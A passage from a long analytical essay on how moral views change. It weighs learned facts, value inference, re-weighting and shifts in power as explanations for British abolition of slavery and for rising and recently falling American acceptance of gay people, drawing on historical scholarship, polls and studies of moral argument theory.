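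### Markets, feeling and moral credit

The historian Thomas Haskell thought that the growth of markets made people more humane. According to the Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, he denied that class interest could explain the origins of abolitionism. He argued that trade gave people new tools and a new moral imagination for responding to suffering they could already see, and showed them that a complicated economy could run on free labour.

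Much of the change Haskell describes comes from learning facts rather than re-weighting values. His example was a stranger starving in a distant country. Most of us don't feel responsible for his death, because we know of no ordinary way to prevent it. Merchants who regularly made and kept long-distance agreements learned that they could affect distant events, and so began to feel responsible for more of them. A merchant who always thought he should prevent suffering when he could, and then discovered that he could prevent more of it, has learned a fact and applied an old value. He has re-weighted his values only if he also came to care about strangers more than that discovery explains.

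Brown describes a more promising candidate for re-weighting. In the eighteenth century, people began to admire intense feeling instead of treating it as something to control. A reader who had learned to value her own pity might give more weight to suffering of every kind. If so, she should also have changed her mind about other issues. Figueroa and Fouka found some support for this in industrialising parishes, which petitioned more against slavery and also for parliamentary reform and the rights of religious minorities. But the pattern would look the same if a group that had always held liberal views had become richer and better organised.

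Brown's own explanation centres on the American Revolution. Before it, almost everyone in the British Empire except the slaves benefited from slavery, and few people in power had reason to raise the subject. The quarrel with America divided the political elite and made it useful to blame someone for slavery. Opposing the slave trade then became a source of moral credit, which is why Brown called his book *Moral Capital*. He claims only that the Revolution created conditions in which an antislavery movement was possible, not that it caused the movement.

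Campaigners could earn credit for themselves as well as for the nation. Brown says that Clarkson was sincere but also saw the campaign as his chance to make a name for himself. In The New York Review of Books, a historian of slavery praised the account of British national honour in Appiah's book on honour, but was not persuaded that honour is the only way to bring about such reforms.

A politician who condemned slavery to look virtuous had not come to care more about slaves. Brown mainly explains why people acted on a moral judgment many of them already held. He thinks antislavery feeling was widespread by the 1780s, and compares it with how many people now eat meat while suspecting it is wrong. If he is right, much of the change in values or beliefs happened before the campaign began, and the burst of petitions in 1788 is poor evidence of when it happened.

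### Did the argument need an alternative?

People can think a practice is bad and still see no point in opposing it. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that until the late 1780s most Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it unchangeable. According to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, people once saw slavery, like poverty, as undesirable but inescapable.

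The philosopher Nigel Pleasants concludes that moral argument was not enough. He argues that people could not seriously condemn slavery as an institution until they had a practical alternative, which the spread of wage labour supplied.

But a feasible alternative is also a fact people can reason with. Suppose a Liverpool shopkeeper gives the slaves' welfare a weight of 0.4 and national prosperity a weight of 0.6. He knows that slavery harms the slaves severely (−0.8), but he thinks nobody else would grow sugar, so that slavery adds a lot to prosperity (+0.6). His verdict is −0.32 + 0.36 = +0.04. If he comes to believe that paid workers could grow most of the sugar, slavery's contribution to prosperity falls to +0.1 and his verdict to −0.32 + 0.06 = −0.26. This is model-updating, because his weights stay the same. Pleasants may therefore be right that the argument failed without an alternative,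 but the alternative could have changed people's verdicts by supplying a fact the argument lacked.

The timing is a problem for Pleasants's view, however. Wage labour had been common in Britain for centuries, and in 1776 Adam Smith had argued in *The Wealth of Nations* that slave labour was the most expensive kind in the end. Smith thought slavery persisted partly because people love to dominate others. Garrett (2025), in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*, describes Smith's explanation as a mixture of economics, psychology and morals. But in 1833 nobody in Britain could be sure that free workers would grow sugar in the tropics. After emancipation, British consumers paid about £5 million a year more for sugar between 1835 and 1846.

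An alternative source of labour also does not give every owner a reason to free his slaves. Martins (2026), in *Capital and Coercion*, found that households in the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, kept accumulating slaves for decades after 1807. He attributes this to the slaves' value as financial assets, not to a need for workers. Such owners might have agreed that hired workers could do the job and still refused to free their slaves.

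### Power, protest and experiment

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has the most developed account of abolition as moral learning. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she names two ways people discover better moral norms: reducing bias in their thinking and trying out new ways of living together.

The bias comes from power. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says that people who can impose rules on others tend to think those rules fair and have little reason to listen to complaints. Her examples include Condorcet and, at greater length, American slaveholders, who wrote volumes claiming that slaves were content and better off than factory workers in the North. She replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers came south asking to be enslaved. Slaves also broke tools, left plantations without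 permission, and killed and ate their owners' pigs.

Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, calls such challenges "contention", which includes argument, litigation, protest and revolution. In her view, slaves declared with each act of resistance that they did not accept the rules. Because she thinks moral rules are ones that everyone could accept together, she counts this resistance as direct evidence that slavery was wrong.

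Resistance could change slavery in at least three ways. It was evidence against the claim that slaves were content, so it could change people's beliefs. It also made the subject hard to avoid, so people who had ignored a conflict in their views might have to think about it. And it could make slavery expensive or unworkable without changing anyone's moral view. In Britain itself, slavery had largely broken down in this last way before the campaign began. The Legal History Blog's *Newman on the End of Slavery in Britain* (2025) reports that by 1772, when a court case tested a master's power over a slave in England, most people of colour in Britain were already free, many of them because they had escaped.

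The Jamaican revolt of 1831–32 probably worked in all three ways. The authorities executed several hundred slaves, and white colonists attacked Baptist and Methodist missionaries. British churchgoers who had cared little about a distant revolt now heard that planters were persecuting their own preachers. Some learned more about the planters, and others may have become angry on behalf of people like themselves.

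In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour after emancipation. She argues that freed people who contested the terms of their work won more freedom than many white abolitionists had planned for them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about their abilities.

After emancipation, the general massacre that some planters had predicted did not happen, but sugar became more expensive in Britain. According to History Today's *Abolition and Victorian Culture War*, freed people in several colonies burned plantations and seized land in protest at continuing inequality. Observers could call emancipation a failure if they judged it by sugar exports, or a success if they judged it by the lives of the freed people. Emancipation tested predictions, but they still needed values to decide which predictions mattered.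 Jamaica's results came too late to influence the 1833 vote, so they can help explain only why few people in Britain later wanted slavery back.

Anderson goes too far when she says that only disruptive action of this kind "really forces change". Many countries have passed laws against cruelty to animals, although animals cannot organise protests. But her account explains, as the emphasis on pamphlets does not, why slaveholders who knew the arguments and the facts could still believe they were doing right. Nobody was in a position to make them take the objections seriously.

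### Did slavery stop paying?

The historian Eric Williams gave a much less flattering explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from the slave trade helped pay for Britain's early industry, which then outgrew the West Indies. British sugar planters depended on protected markets, and manufacturers came to see these as an obstacle. On his account, abolitionists used moral outrage to hide economic motives.

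Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain ended the slave trade against its own economic interest. Brown agrees that the abolition movement arose when the trade was flourishing. David Eltis and Stanley Engerman added that colonial slavery, though profitable, was not central to early industrialisation. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that Britain's efforts against slavery cost it 1.78 per cent of national income each year from 1808 to 1867. More recent research supports Williams on one point, finding that wealth from slaveholding sped up industrialisation in Britain.

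The dispute is partly about what counts as decline. Slavery could be profitable in absolute terms while contributing a shrinking share of a growing economy, leaving fewer Britons with a reason to defend it. This weaker version of Williams's argument survives Drescher's criticism, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of thousands of people went further and signed petitions against slavery. Historians still disagree. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin points to economic factors, while Gelien Matthews stresses the revolutionary conduct of the enslaved.

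Santin (2014), in *From Moral Condemnation to Economic Strategies*, looked for economic motives in what MPs said, comparing abolitionists' speeches between 1789 and 1807 with the votes in Parliament. She concluded that the ban on the trade passed once abolitionists had deliberately added more economic arguments to their moral ones. They argued that the trade was unprofitable and risky, and that Britain had better alternatives. An MP persuaded by these arguments may have changed his overall verdict on the trade because he had learned something about its effects, or he may have voted for what he thought was profitable without condemning the trade. The economic arguments may have won votes, but the timing alone can't establish this, because nineteen years provide few observations and much else changed between the first debates and 1807.

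### Manufacturers and petitions

Figueroa and Fouka tried to combine the economic and moral explanations. In their model, a group campaigns against slavery only if

v > s + c/d

Here v is how much the group values abolition, s is the income it would lose, c is the cost of campaigning, and d is how much its support would raise the chance of success. Suppose manufacturers value abolition at 10, would lose 1 and face a cost of 3. While they are poor, their support raises the chance of success by only 0.2, so v would have to exceed 1 + 3/0.2 = 16, and they don't campaign. When industry makes them rich, their support raises the chance by 0.5, so the threshold falls to 1 + 3/0.5 = 7 and they join the campaign.

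Shopkeepers also value abolition at 10. They have nothing to lose, but their support adds only 0.2, so at a cost of 3 their threshold is 15 and they don't campaign. If the manufacturers' campaign cuts the cost to 1 by making it easier to take part, the threshold falls to 5 and the shopkeepers join. A historian would see many petitions from people who had been silent, although neither group had changed its values or its beliefs about slavery.

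To test the link with industry, Figueroa and Fouka assigned 12,124 petitions from 1788 to 1833 to about 9,000 parishes in England and Wales. Because they had no yearly figures for local industry, they used two proxies. The first combined the share of each parish that lay over coal with the growth of national coal consumption. The second combined the number of water mills in each parish in the fifteenth century with the growth of national industrial output. They then compared each parish with itself over time and removed changes that affected all parishes in a given year.

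Over the whole period, petitions grew about 19 per cent more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and about 21 per cent more in parishes with ten old mills than in those with none. Allowing for geography reduced the coal estimate by about a third and the mill estimate by about a fifth. Parishes with old mills might also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so the researchers made another estimate using only the part of the difference in mills that they could predict from the slope of the land and the flow of water, and it was about twenty times as large as the comparable simple estimate. They suggest reasons for the gap. We can still be fairly confident that industry and petitions grew together, but such a wide gap makes the strength of the relationship much less certain.

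They also looked for manufacturers among individual abolitionists. Local historians used trade directories to find the occupations of 281 of the 2,348 signatories of an 1806 Manchester petition. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43, and tended to sign earlier than other people. By the researchers' estimate, 7.8 per cent of the town's manufacturers signed, compared with 0.5 per cent of its textile workers. This probably exaggerates the difference, because trade directories were more likely to list a factory owner than a weaver. But among 3,463 men with entries in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, manufacturers were also unusually likely to have joined the abolition society in 1787, and only being a Quaker was a stronger predictor of joining.

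The MPs elected in 1832 show a similar pattern. About 38 per cent voted with the abolitionists at least once in the recorded votes on the 1833 Act. MPs with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than others to do so, or 27 points after allowing for party, religion, slave ownership and features of the constituency. MPs who owned slaves were about 20 points less likely than those who didn't.

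Self-interest doesn't seem to fully explain the manufacturers' votes. MPs' positions on free trade did not account for their votes on slavery, although Williams's argument implies that they would, and textile manufacturers voted like other manufacturers. Manufacturers also used more words about harm and fairness, both in debates on slavery and in other debates. This suggests that they had distinctive values, though the count relied on a modern dictionary of moral terms, and manufacturers gave only 368 of the 7,798 speeches.

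But manufacturers were a small minority, and about 20 per cent of British men over 15 signed petitions for abolition in 1833. Figueroa and Fouka think many in the middle classes already had liberal values and joined the campaign once it had powerful supporters. Newspapers in industrial districts printed more religious and humanitarian arguments against slavery than newspapers elsewhere, so readers there may have been persuaded as well as mobilised. The researchers have no measure of what the signatories thought in 1787, so they can't say how many had changed their minds.

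### Revolts and votes

*Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) proposes that slaves influenced Parliament through their owners' finances. Revolts destroyed property and lowered the price of slaves in the colonies where they happened. Owners living in Britain then had more reason to accept abolition with compensation, and they pressured their MPs.

He studied 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales. For each one, he counted the residents who owned slaves in colonies that had large revolts between 1823 and 1832, and checked whether any of its MPs had sided with the abolitionists in at least one of seven votes in June and July 1833. Constituencies with more of these owners were more likely to have such an MP, even after he allowed for the total number of owners, petitions and the decline of sugar exports. He estimates that the revolts account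 for support for abolition in 37 to 43 constituencies.

As a check, he repeated the analysis for one colony at a time. Owners with slaves in Jamaica and Guyana, which had large revolts, seemed to influence votes, while the estimates for Barbados, Antigua and St Vincent, which had none, were not statistically significant. But this is weaker support than it seems, because the estimate for St Vincent was slightly larger than the one for Jamaica and missed significance only because it was less precise.

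The content of the seven votes also counts against his economic explanation. They were about compensation and apprenticeship, and Figueroa and Fouka describe the abolitionist side in such votes as favouring low compensation and better terms for the freed slaves. An owner who hoped that Parliament would buy him out had little reason to want his MP on that side. Leon-Ablan's results are still evidence that revolts mattered, and he found that slave prices in Jamaica fell after a large one. But the revolts may have affected MPs in another way, such as by convincing them that slavery could not last.

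### When power moves and minds stay the same

A practice can end because power passes to people who already opposed it. If an election replaces fifteen supporters of slavery with fifteen opponents in a parliament of a hundred, opponents may go from 40 seats to 55 without anyone learning a fact, re-weighting a value or noticing an inconsistency. The Reform Act of 1832 probably had some of this effect. Opponents can also make it worthwhile for the other side to give in. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) argues that paying the owners was the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. An owner could accept the money and still believe he had done nothing wrong.

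Brown says that Portugal, France and the Netherlands gave up the slave trade because of British diplomacy or force, and that without this pressure they would probably have had no domestic movements against the trade.

The United States is the most useful comparison. Congress also banned the slave trade in 1807, without a mass campaign like Britain's. Americans read the same Bible, appealed to the same ideals of liberty and had far more first-hand knowledge of slavery than the British, yet slavery lasted there until 1865. It ended because the South lost the Civil War, not because slaveholders were persuaded. British slaveholders were a small interest group whose plantations lay thousands of miles from most voters, whereas slaveholders in the American South ran the state governments, and slavery was the basis of the economy. The contrast suggests that arguments and facts are much more effective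 at ending a practice when those who profit from it can't block its abolition.

### How much each process explains

Learning new facts probably contributed substantially to public condemnation of the slave trade. Most Britons had no direct experience of slave ships, both sides argued hard over the facts, and the first mass petitions followed within months of Clarkson's inquiries. The evidence is only moderate, since nobody measured what people believed beforehand. New facts about suffering explain very little about the slaveholders, who already knew about it.

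The case for value-inference is strong for the Quakers and some of the movement's leaders. It is moderate for the wider public, who heard arguments based on their own religion and idea of British liberty. Value-inference explains the timing poorly, because those values had long coexisted with slavery.

Re-weighting may have contributed to the end of British slavery, but this is unproven. The growing admiration for feeling and the breadth of the reform movement are consistent with re-weighting, but new beliefs about what people could change, or the rise of groups that already held liberal values, would explain much of the same evidence. The American Revolution seems mainly to have given people who already disapproved of slavery reasons to act.

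As an explanation of the laws of 1807 and 1833, shifts in power and interests have better support than any one of the three processes alone. Manufacturers had gained influence, slaveholders were becoming easier to outvote or buy out, and revolts had made slavery harder to maintain. But these changes could lead to abolition only if people wanted slavery to end. Without the facts and arguments of the 1780s, it is hard to see why manufacturers would have used their new influence against slavery.

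## Which process changed views of gay people

Pollsters have asked Americans about gay people for decades, so we can see when opinion changed and in which groups. There are no such polls of the people who signed petitions against slavery.

### The rise in acceptance

The polling company Gallup asks about both the law and morality. Its latest results are in *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

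| Opinion of US adults | First asked or early low | Peak | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022 and 2023) | 65% |
| Gay and lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 62% |

Only the second question asks for a moral judgment, since someone can think an act is wrong and still want it to be legal. The share of people giving the accepting answer to each question rose for about two decades and has slipped since.

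Acceptance also rose in most of the world's long-running surveys. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 92 countries on whether homosexuality can be justified. On average, the odds of a yes (the share who say yes divided by the share who say no) grew by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, a country where 20 per cent say yes would reach about 32 per cent ten years later. Of the 33 moral issues in the study, none changed faster. The rate varied between countries, though, and the surveys cover poorer countries less well.

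### Changed minds and new generations

*A psychological account of the unique decline in anti-gay attitudes* (Kumar, Kodipady and Young, 2023) gives the Pew Research Center's figures for each generation's support for same-sex marriage.

| Generation | 2001 | 2019 | Rise in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Millennials | 51% | 74% | 23 |
| Generation X | 49% | 58% | 9 |
| Baby boomers | 32% | 51% | 19 |
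| Silent Generation | 21% | 45% | 24 |
| All adults | 35% | 61% | 26 |

Cohort replacement can't explain most of this. If nobody had changed their mind after 2001, support in 2019 would have been only 51 per cent even if every adult had been a Millennial.

Suppose that in 2019 Millennials and the few younger adults made up 35 per cent of the adult population, Generation X 25 per cent, baby boomers 30 per cent and the Silent Generation 10 per cent. Weighting each generation's support by these shares gives overall support of 60 per cent with the 2019 figures, close to the actual 61, and 42 per cent with the 2001 figures. Replacement would then account for about 7 of the 26 points, and changes within generations for most of the rest. The split is approximate, partly because the oldest Millennials had only just reached adulthood in 2001.

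Downey, in *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, likewise finds a large *period effect*, a change that affects all generations at about the same time. The panel surveys that Kiley and Vaisey analysed also showed some lasting change in the same people's views on gay rights, while adults' views on most subjects barely changed.

Some people may have changed only what they were willing to tell a pollster. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have used a test that is harder to fake. It compares how quickly people sort words and pictures when "gay" is paired with "good" and when "straight" is. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) reports that this implicit anti-gay bias fell by 64 per cent between 2007 and 2020. An earlier analysis by Charlesworth and Banaji, which Kumar and May cite, found a fall of 33 per cent over about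 a decade. The participants were volunteers who visited a website, but the researchers weighted the results to keep the mix of ages, politics and other characteristics constant. The results make it unlikely that people merely learned to give polite answers, but they can't show that people stopped thinking homosexuality wrong, because a quick association isn't a moral judgement.

### An explanation that keeps values fixed

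Eriksson and Strimling (2015) proposed *moral argument theory* in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*. The theory explains in four steps how adults could change their verdicts without changing their values.

1. People sometimes hear arguments for opinions they don't hold.
2. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone. Arguments about authority, loyalty and purity appeal mainly to conservatives.
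3. People on both sides of an issue largely agree about which arguments support which side. For instance, people usually defend gay marriage by appealing to fairness and liberty, and oppose it by appealing to purity and authority.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when an argument appeals to something they already care about.

Suppose a town has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group supports gay marriage. Everyone hears a random neighbour argue for that neighbour's opinion. Conservatives who hear an argument against their own view switch 20 per cent of the time, whichever side they are on. Liberals also switch 20 per cent of the time when the argument favours gay marriage, but only 10 per cent when it opposes it.

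In the first round, 50 liberals come to support gay marriage and 25 stop supporting it, so support among liberals rises from 500 to 525. Among conservatives, 50 switch in each direction and support stays at 500. But in the next round, 1,025 of the 2,000 townspeople argue for gay marriage, so conservatives hear slightly more arguments for it than against it, and two or three more of them start supporting it than stop. Support rises first among liberals and then among conservatives, although nobody in the town has changed how much they care about fairness or purity.

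If opinion changed this way, the main process was value-inference, in which people accept the conclusion of an argument from values they already hold. But real arguments often also contain facts. A man who hears that a hospital kept his colleague from her dying partner's bedside may object because he has learned what the law allowed, which would be model-updating.

Strimling told the magazine Nautilus that effective arguments move public opinion only if people are discussing the question. This part of the theory may help explain the timing of the American shift. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, dates its start to 1992, when Bill Clinton campaigned for president on promises of gay rights. Appeals to fairness were much older, but a presidential campaign could have brought them to far more people.

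### Does the theory predict which issues move?

To test the theory, researchers ask people which kinds of argument they could use for each side of an issue. If someone thinks two of four generally accepted kinds support "yes" and one supports "no", the *argument advantage* of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average these scores across participants and compare the averages with changes in opinion polls.

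In 2019, Strimling, Vartanova, Jansson and Eriksson did this for 74 issues over 44 years of American polling. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that support from arguments about harm and fairness explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed. Support from the other kinds of argument explained little.

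The 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They recruited 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate the arguments, and the two countries' ratings were nearly identical. The preregistered analysis found a correlation between argument advantage and opinion change of 0.87 for ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen issues in another. Across all the data it was 0.63, which corresponds to about 40 per cent of the variation in opinion change. The result doesn't depend on gay rights alone, since the published figures for the first set still give a correlation of about 0.8 when homosexuality is left out.

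| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.9 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.8 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.4 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.7 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | × 1.3 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | × 0.8 |

The theory fails badly on immigrants' rights, which have a large argument advantage but lost support. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing immigration made people worry about its social and economic effects, which the theory leaves out. The theory also has trouble explaining why acceptance of soft drugs grew much faster than acceptance of abortion, since their argument advantages are almost the same.

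The ratings are also recent, so fairness may seem to support gay rights so clearly today because the campaign for them succeeded. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tested whether the theory could predict American opinion in 2018 from polls up to 2010. Across 63 opinions, the theory's typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. The ratings therefore add information beyond the trends, but those used in this test also came from studies published long after 2010.

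### Do the arguments move individuals?

In an experiment, Jansson and Strimling asked Americans how far they agreed with nine moral positions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The participants answered again a week later. Before they did, a randomly chosen third read an argument about harm or fairness for each position, and another third read an argument about authority, loyalty or purity. For same-sex marriage, the first group read that a ban is discrimination, and the second group read that marriage makes relationships and society more stable. The analysis covers 375 people.

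| Average change in agreement | No argument | Authority, loyalty or purity | Harm or fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

As the theory predicts, arguments about harm and fairness changed opinions in both groups, while the other arguments changed only conservatives' opinions. Each successful kind of argument shifted opinion by about half a standard deviation (0.44 to 0.54) compared with reading nothing. That is only 8 or 9 points on a 200-point scale, but participants had read just a few sentences on each issue.

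People who cared more about harm and fairness also changed their views more after reading arguments about them, as we would expect if the arguments drew on values they already had. However, the researchers measured those values only after people had read the arguments. Some arguments also made factual claims, such as that the pornography business puts women at risk of abuse, so the experiment can't separate inference from learning. It also can't show how much views on same-sex marriage in particular changed, or whether any change lasted.

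Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) used two long-running American surveys to compare people who often discuss politics with people who rarely do. Liberals who discussed politics one standard deviation more often had about 13 per cent higher odds of holding the opinion with the argument advantage. The difference was larger on issues where the advantage was larger. Conservatives showed little difference either way. These results fit the theory, but committed liberals may simply enjoy talking about politics more. The study controlled for education, age and use of the news media, but not for everything that might make someone both talkative and liberal.

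### Learning that someone you love is gay

Arguments about fairness apply to many groups, so they don't fully explain why views of gay people changed so much faster than views of other groups. Implicit anti-gay bias fell by 64 per cent. Over the same period, implicit bias against Black people fell by 25 per cent, and implicit bias about age, disability and weight hardly changed.

Kumar and colleagues point out that people can hide their sexual orientation and that gay people are born into every kind of family. Many straight people have therefore discovered that an old friend, a brother or a daughter is gay, whereas a white American rarely discovers that an old friend is Black. These straight people already cared about the person, so they found it hard to believe that the person had done anything wrong. They could also see no relevant difference between this person and gay strangers. This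 is consistency reasoning, as in Mei's comparison of pigs with dogs.

Suppose Walter thinks homosexuality is wrong, and his sister Joan tells him that she is gay and has lived happily with another woman for ten years. If he thought gay relationships were wrong because he believed they made people miserable, her news undermines his reason. If he had no such belief, but can't condemn Joan or find a difference between her and other gay women, he may infer that homosexuality isn't wrong. He might also just feel less uneasy about gay people or more sympathetic toward them.

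Feelings may matter most. Research on contact between groups suggests that lower anxiety and greater empathy explain more of the fall in prejudice than greater knowledge does. This is evidence against the idea that Walter mainly needed more information about gay people in general. It is weaker evidence against inference, because learning that Joan is gay could be enough to prompt it. Feeling less anxious could also help Walter take the comparison seriously, or he could feel less anxious because he has already accepted it.

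An interviewer could check whether Walter's feelings had re-weighted his values by asking about other practices he used to condemn as impure. If he has softened towards those too, purity probably matters less to him now. If he has changed his mind only about gay people, inference or a new belief is the more likely cause. If he accepts Joan but still condemns gay strangers, he has only made an exception for her.

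Kumar and colleagues observe that many people still don't accept gay people who are polyamorous or do sex work, and that gay people who live in conventional families have gained the most. People seem to have extended their approval to lives that resembled ones they already approved of. Consistency reasoning would produce this pattern, but a general loss of interest in sexual purity would not.

The second part of their explanation is that many Americans came to think people are born gay. If sexual orientation isn't a choice, it makes little sense to blame people for it or try to change it. This is model-updating if the belief came before the tolerance. But someone who had already become more tolerant might find the belief attractive because it justified her new view. Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving people evidence that orientation depends partly on experience. Those whose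 tolerance depends on the belief should become less tolerant.

Downey cites Pew's repeated finding that people who know they have a gay friend or relative are substantially more likely to support gay rights. This doesn't prove that contact makes people more tolerant. Joan may have told Walter, and not their other brother, because she expected Walter to take it well. Contact and tolerance probably reinforce each other, since each kind reaction makes coming out easier. This could help explain why acceptance rose so quickly, but it also makes the separate effect of contact hard to measure.

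The law may have contributed too. Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia* describes a study by Eugene Ofosu and colleagues, who found that anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast in a state after it legalised same-sex marriage. A new law can show people what their neighbours think, let them meet married gay couples, or make disapproval less respectable. Only some of these effects involve learning or inference.

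### Why views of abortion moved less

In *Trends in public opinion*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues report that American opinion moved dramatically on gay rights but barely on abortion. They argue that this is because both sides of the abortion debate can appeal to harm. Someone who thinks a foetus has interests can oppose abortion without mentioning purity or authority. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling gives the same reason for slower change on euthanasia and pornography.

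The contrast rules out any explanation on which Americans became more liberal about everything at the same speed, but it helps less in choosing between the remaining explanations. Contact might have changed views of abortion too, since women who have had abortions also belong to every kind of family and can keep it private. But a gay man has to tell someone if he wants to bring his partner to a family dinner, while a woman can have an abortion and never mention it again.

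Re-weighting can also explain the contrast. Suppose a voter gives a weight of 0.5 to fairness and liberty and 0.5 to purity and tradition. She thinks gay marriage does a lot for fairness and liberty (+0.6) and equal damage to purity and tradition (−0.6), so her verdict is 0. She thinks abortion does less for fairness and liberty (+0.2), because she also worries about the foetus, and some damage to purity and tradition (−0.4), so her verdict is −0.1. If the weights move to 0.6 and 0.4, her verdict on gay marriage rises to +0.12 and her verdict on abortion to only −0.04. Her verdict on gay marriage has moved twice as far, as we would expect from moral argument theory, but it moved because her values changed.

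The correlations across issues therefore can't show that people's weights stayed fixed. In the 2025 study, support from arguments about authority, loyalty and purity predicted change at least as strongly as support from the other arguments did, but in the opposite direction (−0.65, compared with 0.63). A fading concern for purity would have produced the same result. Strimling and colleagues think it plausible that the differences between societies' values stayed fairly stable over a few decades, but they didn't track anyone's values over time.

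The speed of the change is the best reason to attribute it to inference and new facts rather than re-weighting. Baby boomers' support for same-sex marriage rose by 19 percentage points in eighteen years, and adults' general priorities rarely change that fast. Someone can reverse her judgment as soon as she sees what her values imply or learns that her brother is gay. Re-weighting better explains part of the gap between generations, though young people also grew up hearing different arguments and knowing more openly gay people.

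### The decline since 2022

Most of the recent fall has been among Republicans. Gallup reports that their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026, while Democrats' support stayed at 87 per cent. The share of Republicans who call gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points, to 35 per cent. Some of this may be because different people now call themselves Republicans, but that can't explain why support fell among Americans as a whole.

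Charlesworth and colleagues found that implicit bias also rose from 2021 to 2024, using data from 2.5 million Americans. Bias against gay people rose more among conservatives than among others. Across the seven kinds of bias in the study, bias rose more among younger people, who had previously shown the largest falls, than among older people. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, agree that young men have become notably less supportive, but reject the usual explanations that they have become more religious or more conservative.

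Moral argument theory did not predict an 18-point fall in conservative support in four years. In its model, the change in conservative support each round is proportional to liberal support minus conservative support. As long as liberals are more supportive, conservative support should rise, or stay level if conservatives talk only to each other. The theory's defenders can reply that it leaves out politicians' statements and court rulings, and that arguments may still win in the long run. But the fall shows that the forces it leaves out can be stronger than arguments for a while.

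The fall is also hard to explain by contact, since people with a gay relative still know that the relative is gay. Gallup notes that it came as conservative leaders were attacking diversity programmes. Some Republicans may have accepted same-sex marriage because people they trusted had stopped opposing it, and changed back when those people did. If so, their earlier acceptance was partly conformity, and fewer people had reasoned their way to a new view than the rise before 2022 suggests. Others may have heard a new argument or come to believe something new about the effects of gay rights. Pollsters could start to separate these groups by asking people who changed back whether they have a close gay friend or relative, and what they think is different now. People who had worked out that there was no relevant difference between a gay relative and a gay stranger should be the least likely to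 change back.

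## Whether the process makes a change progress

Americans who accept gay people see the long rise in acceptance as progress and the recent fall as decline, while Americans who don't accept them see the reverse. Both groups are judging by the values they hold now. Subhan, the sceptic in *Whither Moral Progress?*, objected that by this standard even a random walk in values looks like progress. Someone who kept the original values throughout would think that things had been getting worse.

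An online essay, *Value evolution*, denies that there could ever be evidence that values have improved. It argues that a society that thought other values were better would already have adopted them, so every society will prefer its own. But people can use most of their values to criticise one, and they can suspect that they are wrong without yet knowing how. For example, someone unsure whether chimpanzees count morally as people can easily imagine a wiser civilisation condemning how we treat them.

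### Would the earlier person agree?

Judging a change by the values a person holds afterwards favours whatever change happened, so it is fairer to use the values she held before. The test is whether she would have accepted the new verdict before the change if she had been given the new facts and time to think.

Ruth passes because, before she read the article, she would have said that buying bacon was wrong if sows really lived in stalls too narrow to turn round in. Mei passes too, since she already thought crating dogs was cruel and was surer of that than of her view about pork. The younger Daniel would probably have rejected the change. He knew as much about poultry sheds as the older Daniel does, and might have said that fatherhood had made his older self sentimental. Even if hens matter as much as the older Daniel believes, as a moral realist might hold, the younger Daniel could not have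 worked that out from the values he had then.

By contrast, someone who judges a re-weighting by her later values will endorse it whichever direction it went. Suppose Clara reads the inspector's report and, with her old weights, narrowly turns against forced labour (−0.02). As she ages, she cares less about the labourers and more about order, until her weights are 0.2 for the labourers and 0.8 for order. Her verdict is now −0.16 + 0.40 = +0.24, so she approves again. She thinks she has grown wiser, while her younger self would have called the change a lapse, and neither has made a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic.

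Some people welcome a change in their values before it happens. If the younger Daniel had been ashamed of feeling nothing in the poultry shed, he would have wanted to become the man he later was. Value-updating can pass the test in such cases because the person's earlier values included a view about what to care about.

### Changes our ancestors would have welcomed

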